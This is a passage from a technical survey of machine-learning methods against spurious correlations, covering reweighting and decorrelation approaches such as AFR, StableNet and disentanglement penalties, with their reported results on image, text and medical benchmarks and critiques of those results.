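According to Hill and colleagues, two substitutes for attribute labels work because they balance the groups indirectly. One is class balancing, which needs only the class labels. It can help when the minority group belongs to a small class, like the blond men in CelebA, but it would change nothing in our example, where the classes are already equal. MultiNLI also has equal classes, and on that dataset ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining that Hill and colleagues tried without group labels.

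The other substitute is AFR, which gives an example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$ (after a correction for class size), where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct label. A model that follows the shortcut makes its mistakes where the shortcut is wrong, so those examples get more weight. In the 80%/90% example, a least-squares fit with these weights, using the true training probabilities for $\hat p$, gives coefficients of 0.26 on $C$ and 0.09 on $V$ at $\gamma = 3$, so the prediction follows the core feature. At $\gamma = 4$ the coefficients are 0.12 and −0.22, and the classifier predicts the opposite of the shortcut. The training data alone do not show which value is right. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that earlier methods which inferred the groups tuned such settings on validation data with many minority examples, so those methods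 also relied on someone knowing the minority groups.

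## Whether decorrelation works in deep networks

All the methods so far require specifying what to decorrelate. In a table, each column has a fixed meaning, so an analyst can at least ask whether temperature correlates with rainfall. A deep network computes its own features and need not represent the bird and the background in separate coordinates. If each coordinate mixes the two, removing the correlations between coordinates may have little effect on the correlation between bird and background.

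### When coordinates mix core and spurious content

Suppose the core feature $c$ and the spurious feature $s$ both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A network might represent them as

$$z_1 = \frac{c+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $(\mathrm{Var}(c) - \mathrm{Var}(s))/2$, which is zero whatever the correlation between $c$ and $s$. If $c$ and $s$ are jointly normal, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are also independent, so a method that removes dependence between the coordinates would leave the data unchanged.

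With binary features the result is worse. Let $c$ and $s$ be 1 or −1 and match in 95% of the examples, as in Waterbirds. In a matching example $z_2$ is zero and $z_1$ is not, and in a mismatched example it is the other way round, so the coordinates are strongly dependent. Let $p$ be the weighted share of matching examples. If each group contains equally many positive and negative cases, the covariance between any function of $z_1$ and any function of $z_2$ is

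$$k\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $k$ depends only on the two functions. This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where core and spurious features are independent, and zero at $p = 1$, where they always match. Starting from 0.95, independence weighting would therefore reduce the weight of the mismatched examples, which are the only ones that contradict the shortcut.

Real networks fall between this extreme and a clean separation. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, measured how much each coordinate of a pretrained network responds to the bird and how much to the background. With ResNet-50, a linear classifier on all 2,048 coordinates had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2% on Waterbirds. Keeping only the 100 coordinates that responded most to the bird raised this to 67.7%. After they rotated the representation at random,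 the same kind of selection gave only 55.8% with 300 coordinates, so the original axes carry some meaning. But with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, selecting coordinates made the classifier worse.

To find better axes, Darbinyan and colleagues then trained a linear map that splits the representation into a part for the label, a part for the background and a remainder, and penalised dependence between the first two parts. They applied the penalty to data with equal groups, because label and background are correlated in the original data. A classifier on the label part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after a further reduction to 20 dimensions, close to the 82.9% they obtained by training on images with balanced backgrounds. The method requires knowing the background of every training image, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the balanced data.

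### StableNet

StableNet is the best-known attempt to bring independence weighting to deep networks without such labels. In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) had to deal with possible nonlinear dependence between features, and with the heavy computation needed to learn a weight for every image in a large training set while the features keep changing.

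For the first problem they use random Fourier features, which are functions of the form

$$h(x) = \sqrt2\cos(\omega x + \phi),$$

with $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ drawn evenly between 0 and $2\pi$. In the earlier example of uncorrelated but dependent variables, where $A$ is −1, 0 or 1 and $B = A^2$, $\cos(A)$ and $\cos(B)$ are always equal. Zhang and colleagues draw five such functions for each feature and add up the squared covariances between the two sets. If the sum is near zero, the two features are probably close to independent.

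Training then repeats these steps for each batch of images:

1. Run the batch through the network to get its features.
2. Add saved features and weights that summarise earlier batches.
3. Adjust the weights of the current images to make the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features small, with the saved weights fixed.
4. Update the network on the batch, using the new weights in the loss.
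5. Blend the batch's features and weights into the saved ones.

At test time the network runs as usual, without weights.

There are reasons to doubt that this achieves independence. ResNet-18, the network in most of the tests, has 512 features in its last layer. They form 130,816 pairs, with 25 covariances each, and step 3 can adjust only one weight per image in the batch. DWR already worked poorly with 780 pairs and 2,000 weights. The saved features are also less informative than they seem, because each is an average over unrelated images. Such averages tend towards a normal distribution, which preserves linear correlation but mostly removes other forms of dependence. Like DWR, StableNet only reduces dependence between pairs of features, so it would correct nothing in the $S_1S_2$ example.

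Another oddity of the published formula is that it multiplies each feature by the weight before computing the covariance, so the weight is squared. For two binary features that match in 95% of cases, the covariance in the formula would vanish when the mismatched examples had 4.4 times the weight of the others, but removing the correlation requires 19 times the weight. At 4.4 times, the features would still match in 81% of the weighted data. This may be a mistake in the notation rather than the code.

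The results on PACS, VLCS, NICO and MNIST-M were nevertheless good for 2021. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. In both, the models trained on three sources and were tested on the fourth. NICO shows objects in varied contexts, and MNIST-M shows handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds.

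| Test | ERM | StableNet | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sources of similar size | 79.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| PACS, one source dominant | 72.9% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| VLCS, sources of similar size | 72.5% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| VLCS, one source dominant | 61.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| NICO, one context dominant | 51.7% | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| MNIST-M, 95% dominant background | 66.1% | 75.5% | 71.4% |

The first four rows provide little evidence about correlation shift. Testing on sketches when the training data contains none creates a diversity shift, for which independence weighting has no theoretical guarantee. MNIST-M tests correlation shift more directly, because the background that dominated one digit in training dominated a different digit at test time. The improvement over ERM grew with the strength of the shortcut, from 0.4 points with random backgrounds to 3.1 points when 70% of a digit's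 images shared a dominant background and 9.4 points at 95%. We would expect this pattern if the weights weakened the shortcut.

An ablation on NICO also supports the mechanism, since a version of StableNet that removed only linear correlations was less accurate than the full method. The saved features mainly made the results vary less between runs. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the learned weights with random weights of the same spread, which would have shown whether some of the gain comes from weighting itself rather than from decorrelation.

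Tuning could explain part of the lead over rival methods. Zhang and colleagues ran three of the four rivals with the hyperparameters from the rivals' original papers, although the tests with a dominant source were new. ERM is also harder to beat than it looks. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that on DomainBed, a standard set of image tests, carefully implemented ERM matched or beat many specialised methods, though their own experiments cover only diversity shift. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) holds that a benchmark can be used to compare remedies only if ERM is first shown to fail on it.

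A later benchmark, *NICO++* (2022), lists StableNet among the effective methods of its time, with an overall accuracy of about 79% to 80%. *NICO++* and StableNet share some authors, so the benchmark is not an independent replication.

### How much of the gain comes from decorrelation

Two other methods combine decorrelation with another technique. The older one, from *Out-of-distribution Generalization via Partial Feature Decorrelation* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2020), changes the representation without weighting the examples. It trains a second network to predict each feature from all the others, and the prediction represents the part of the feature that depends on the rest. It then trains the image classifier with a penalty on the covariance between these predictions and the other features. The penalty sums each feature's covariances before squaring, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

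In the NICO experiment, each animal had one dominant context in training, five times as common as the average of its other contexts, and the proportions of contexts varied at test time.

| Method | Dominant context 4 times as common | Others 5 times as common | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 43.2% | 37.2% | 6.0 |
| CNBB, an earlier reweighting method | 44.2% | 39.1% | 5.1 |
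| Partial decorrelation | 49.3% | 41.3% | 8.0 |

Partial decorrelation is the most accurate in both columns, but it loses the most accuracy when the contexts change. Guo and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50, while Zhang and colleagues note that CNBB was designed for AlexNet, a much older network. Without a result for plain ResNet-50, the stronger network is at least as good an explanation for the higher accuracy as decorrelation.

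Their other image test was Colored MNIST, where adding the penalty to IRM raised accuracy from 66.9% to 67.5%. The standard deviations were 2.5 and 1.8 points, so this is not evidence of an improvement. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) notes that the task is designed to allow hyperparameter tuning on the test environment for every method, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

Guo and colleagues had clearer success in simulations like those of Kuang and colleagues. With 2,000 examples and ten features, the average error in the spurious coefficients was 0.097 for least squares, 0.060 for DWR and 0.025 for their method. But here they gave the second network's predictions to the regression as extra features instead of using the penalty. In the $S_1S_2$ example, the prediction of $V$ from the core features would supply the missing product, so $V$ would get no weight. The simulation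 therefore shows the value of a better-specified model. Their method's average prediction error was higher than that of least squares, 0.613 against 0.583, although it varied much less between test environments.

The evidence from text is stronger. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, apply StableNet's weights to BERT's sentence representations. They add a second step, called purification, which finds the words that most influence the loss and trains the network to increase the mutual information between those words and the sentence representation.

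One model was trained on MultiNLI and another on FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence. HANS contains sentence pairs for which word overlap, a common shortcut in MultiNLI, gives the wrong answer. In the two versions of FEVER Symmetric, clues in the wording of claims are similarly unreliable.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
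| BERT | 84.3% | 61.1% | 85.4% | 55.2% | 63.2% |
| Purification only | 84.7% | 63.2% | 85.9% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| Decorrelation only | 82.6% | 68.7% | 83.6% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Both | 83.2% | 70.3% | 84.5% | 65.2% | 69.2% |

Decorrelation alone accounts for 7.6 of the 9.2 points gained on HANS and 9.1 of the 10 points gained on the first version of FEVER Symmetric. It loses just under two points on ordinary test data, as we would expect from a method that weakens a useful shortcut. When Dou and colleagues replaced the weights with a β-VAE, a network that learns a compressed representation with nearly independent parts, accuracy on HANS fell from 70.3% to 67.3%. They suggest the compression discards useful information.

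The size of these gains is less certain than it appears from the table. Dou and colleagues set aside part of the MultiNLI training data for tuning, but report that the best number of random Fourier features differed between the shifted test sets. For the two versions of FEVER Symmetric, it was twice and four times the number of original features, and the best share of words to keep also differed. Both versions test models trained on the same data, so ordinary validation data could not have favoured different settings for each, and the shifted sets probably influenced the choice. Dou and colleagues also average their results over five runs, which they describe as highly variable, but the table gives no standard deviations.

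### A comparison on medical images

The most informative recent test separates rebalancing the data from penalising dependence in the representation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ten training methods on three tasks, each with one known shortcut:

- In handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was the thickness of the line.
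- In chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex.
- In scans of the retina, the task was to detect deposits called drusen, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitates noise from the scanner.

The training images were selected so that label and shortcut matched in 95% of cases and each was evenly split. Strong correlations like this occur in practice. In one widely used collection of X-rays for detecting COVID-19, nearly all the positive cases came from a single source.

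Each network compresses an image into four numbers. The first two have to predict the label and the other two the shortcut. Ordinary training optimises only these predictions. Three methods add a penalty intended to make the two halves independent, using distance correlation (which is zero only for independent variables), an estimate of mutual information called MINE, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). An adversarial method instead keeps all four numbers together and trains the network so that a second classifier cannot recover the shortcut from them. Müller and Berens tried every method with and without rebalancing, a form of group balancing that shows the network rare combinations of label and shortcut more often.

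The hardest test reverses the correlation, so that 95% of the images show combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% for guessing).

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 93% |
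| Adversarial with rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| MINE | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| MINE with rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| MMD | 91% | 49% | 82% |
| MMD with rebalancing | 97% | 77% | 93% |

Rebalancing alone explains most of the improvement. On the X-rays, it raised the AUROC by 38 points, and adding a distance-correlation penalty raised it by only one more, well within the variation between runs. The penalty made a clearer difference on the retina scans, where it raised the result from 90% to 98% and reduced the standard deviation from 9 points to almost zero.

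Without rebalancing, the distance-correlation penalty barely helped on the X-rays. This fits the proof by Funke and colleagues that independent parts of a representation cannot fully encode correlated attributes. The label and the shortcut have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, so the penalty works against accurate prediction until rebalancing removes the correlation.

MINE is harder to fit into this explanation, because it did well without rebalancing. On balanced digits, a classifier could predict the label from the first half 90% of the time and the line thickness from the second half 100% of the time. If its errors on the label are equally common for thick and thin digits, the predicted label would match the line thickness in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the training images. MINE therefore removed the shortcut even though the two halves must have remained dependent in training,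 despite the penalty meant to make them independent. Longer training may have helped, since MINE took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with 1 minute for ordinary training and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

The formula Müller and Berens use for MMD does not measure dependence. It compares the distribution of the first half of the features with that of the second, so it is zero if the two distributions are the same, even if the halves are exact copies of each other. This explains MMD's poor results more simply than their suggestion that the measure is sensitive to how the features are distributed. The results are therefore no evidence against penalties that do measure dependence.

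Müller and Berens also tested how much information about the shortcut remained in the half that should encode only the label. They tried to predict the shortcut from that half on balanced data, where 50% accuracy means that no information remains.

| Method | Digits | X-rays | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% |
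| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% |

After rebalancing, the representation still held plenty of information about the shortcut, but the predictions relied on it much less, so a network can encode a spurious feature without relying on it heavily. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by retraining the last layer of many networks on data without the spurious correlation. Features from ordinary training were highly competitive with features from methods designed for robustness across groups, and architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality. If balanced data can correct the last layer, there is less reason to decorrelate the layers beneath it. Decorrelating them could still matter if someone later reuses the representation for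 another task without balanced data.

The strength at which a shortcut makes these methods worthwhile depends on the task. For the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until more than 85% of the training images matched. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points on the reversed test. At 98%, the best gained 25 to 30, while distance correlation and MMD without rebalancing gained only about 10. On the retina scans, the benefit began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, where the shortcut occurs naturally, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but the adversarial method became worse above 90% unless Müller and Berens also rebalanced the data.

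Model selection is less of a concern here than in the earlier studies, because Müller and Berens chose the best version of each model by its validation loss on held-out parts of the confounded training data. However, they set the other hyperparameters separately for each method and dataset, so some methods may have been tuned better than others. The networks were small by current standards, and the two used for medical images were not pretrained.

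A more basic limit is that every method, including ordinary training, used the shortcut's label for each image, so the study only shows what to do about a shortcut someone has already identified. A model may switch to another shortcut when that one stops working.

### Penalties without labels for the shortcut

Decorrelation penalties are common in self-supervised learning, where a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same unlabelled image. The easiest way to do that is to give every image the same representation, which would be useless. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) describes how two methods, Barlow Twins and VICReg, prevent this collapse. VICReg has one term that keeps the standard deviation of each feature above a threshold and another that penalises covariances between features. The covariance penalty is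 meant to stop features from repeating the same information, and robustness to correlation shift would be a side effect.

This side effect is not guaranteed. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) gives the example of medical images in which most old patients are sick and most young ones healthy. A network can do well on these typical patients by encoding whichever attribute, age or disease, is easier to learn and suppressing the other. A covariance penalty does not prevent this, because it can be zero when one coordinate encodes age, another encodes image brightness, and none encodes the disease.

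The penalty could also help. Suppose that the network has encoded both attributes, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. It can bring the penalty to zero without losing information by using the coordinates

$$\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{3.8}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{0.2}}.$$

This is whitening, and it stretches the features 4.4 times as much along the direction in which the attributes differ as along the direction in which they agree. A regularised classifier trained on these features would then be less likely to ignore the difference, as with the linear probes of Holstege and colleagues. No one appears to have tested which of the two outcomes is more common in trained networks.

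Direct evidence supports a more selective penalty. In the ablations in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, suppressing the spurious term and strengthening the core term each raised worst-group accuracy, and doing both raised it most.

### Which feature wins when the correlation is perfect

If two features always occur together in training, no reweighting can separate them, and the outcome depends on which one the network tends to use. In experiments in 2026, for example, a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to distinguish computer code with Spanish text from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

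The same experiments covered 37 text features, such as formality, emotional tone and whether the text contains a lie, in 663 pairs. A single strength score per feature predicted the winner in more than 90% of pairs, for both fine-tuned models and linear probes. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

For probes, there is a simple reason why such a score works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors by which two features shift the network's activations, so that the average activation is $m + a + b$ in one class and $m - a - b$ in the other. A simple probe uses the difference between the class averages, which points along $a + b$. An example with the first feature but the opposite of the second has the average activation $m + a - b$, and its score relative to $m$ is

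$$(a+b)^\top(a-b) = \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The probe relies on the feature that shifts the activations more, as the scale explanation predicts. After whitening, it would rely on the more precise feature, which may still be the shortcut.

Fine-tuned models followed this rule less closely. For example, a single odd string of characters influenced them much more than its effect on the activations would suggest. An instruction that named the intended feature also usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it, but hardly affected a probe. Scale therefore explains shortcuts well in linear probes, but only partly in networks that can still change their features.

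*Complexity Matters* (2024) studied networks that learn a core and a spurious feature at the same time, and found that the outcome depends on how complex each feature is and how strongly the spurious one correlates with the label. When the spurious feature was easier, the network learned the core feature more slowly and tended to retain the spurious one afterwards. This is a problem for methods that identify the spurious feature by assuming the network learns it first, because the two learning phases overlap.

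The most direct remedy is to add data that breaks the perfect correlation. In the language-model experiments, adding one of the two missing combinations (such as English code, labelled as code) was enough for the model to get the other right in 69% of pairs. Most failures occurred when the intended feature was much weaker than the competing one.

Outside knowledge can sometimes replace new data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses the broader category that the classes share ("bird" in Waterbirds) to separate relevant from irrelevant parts of the representation. The method's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on the usual version of Waterbirds and 83.0% on the version in which every training bird matches its background.
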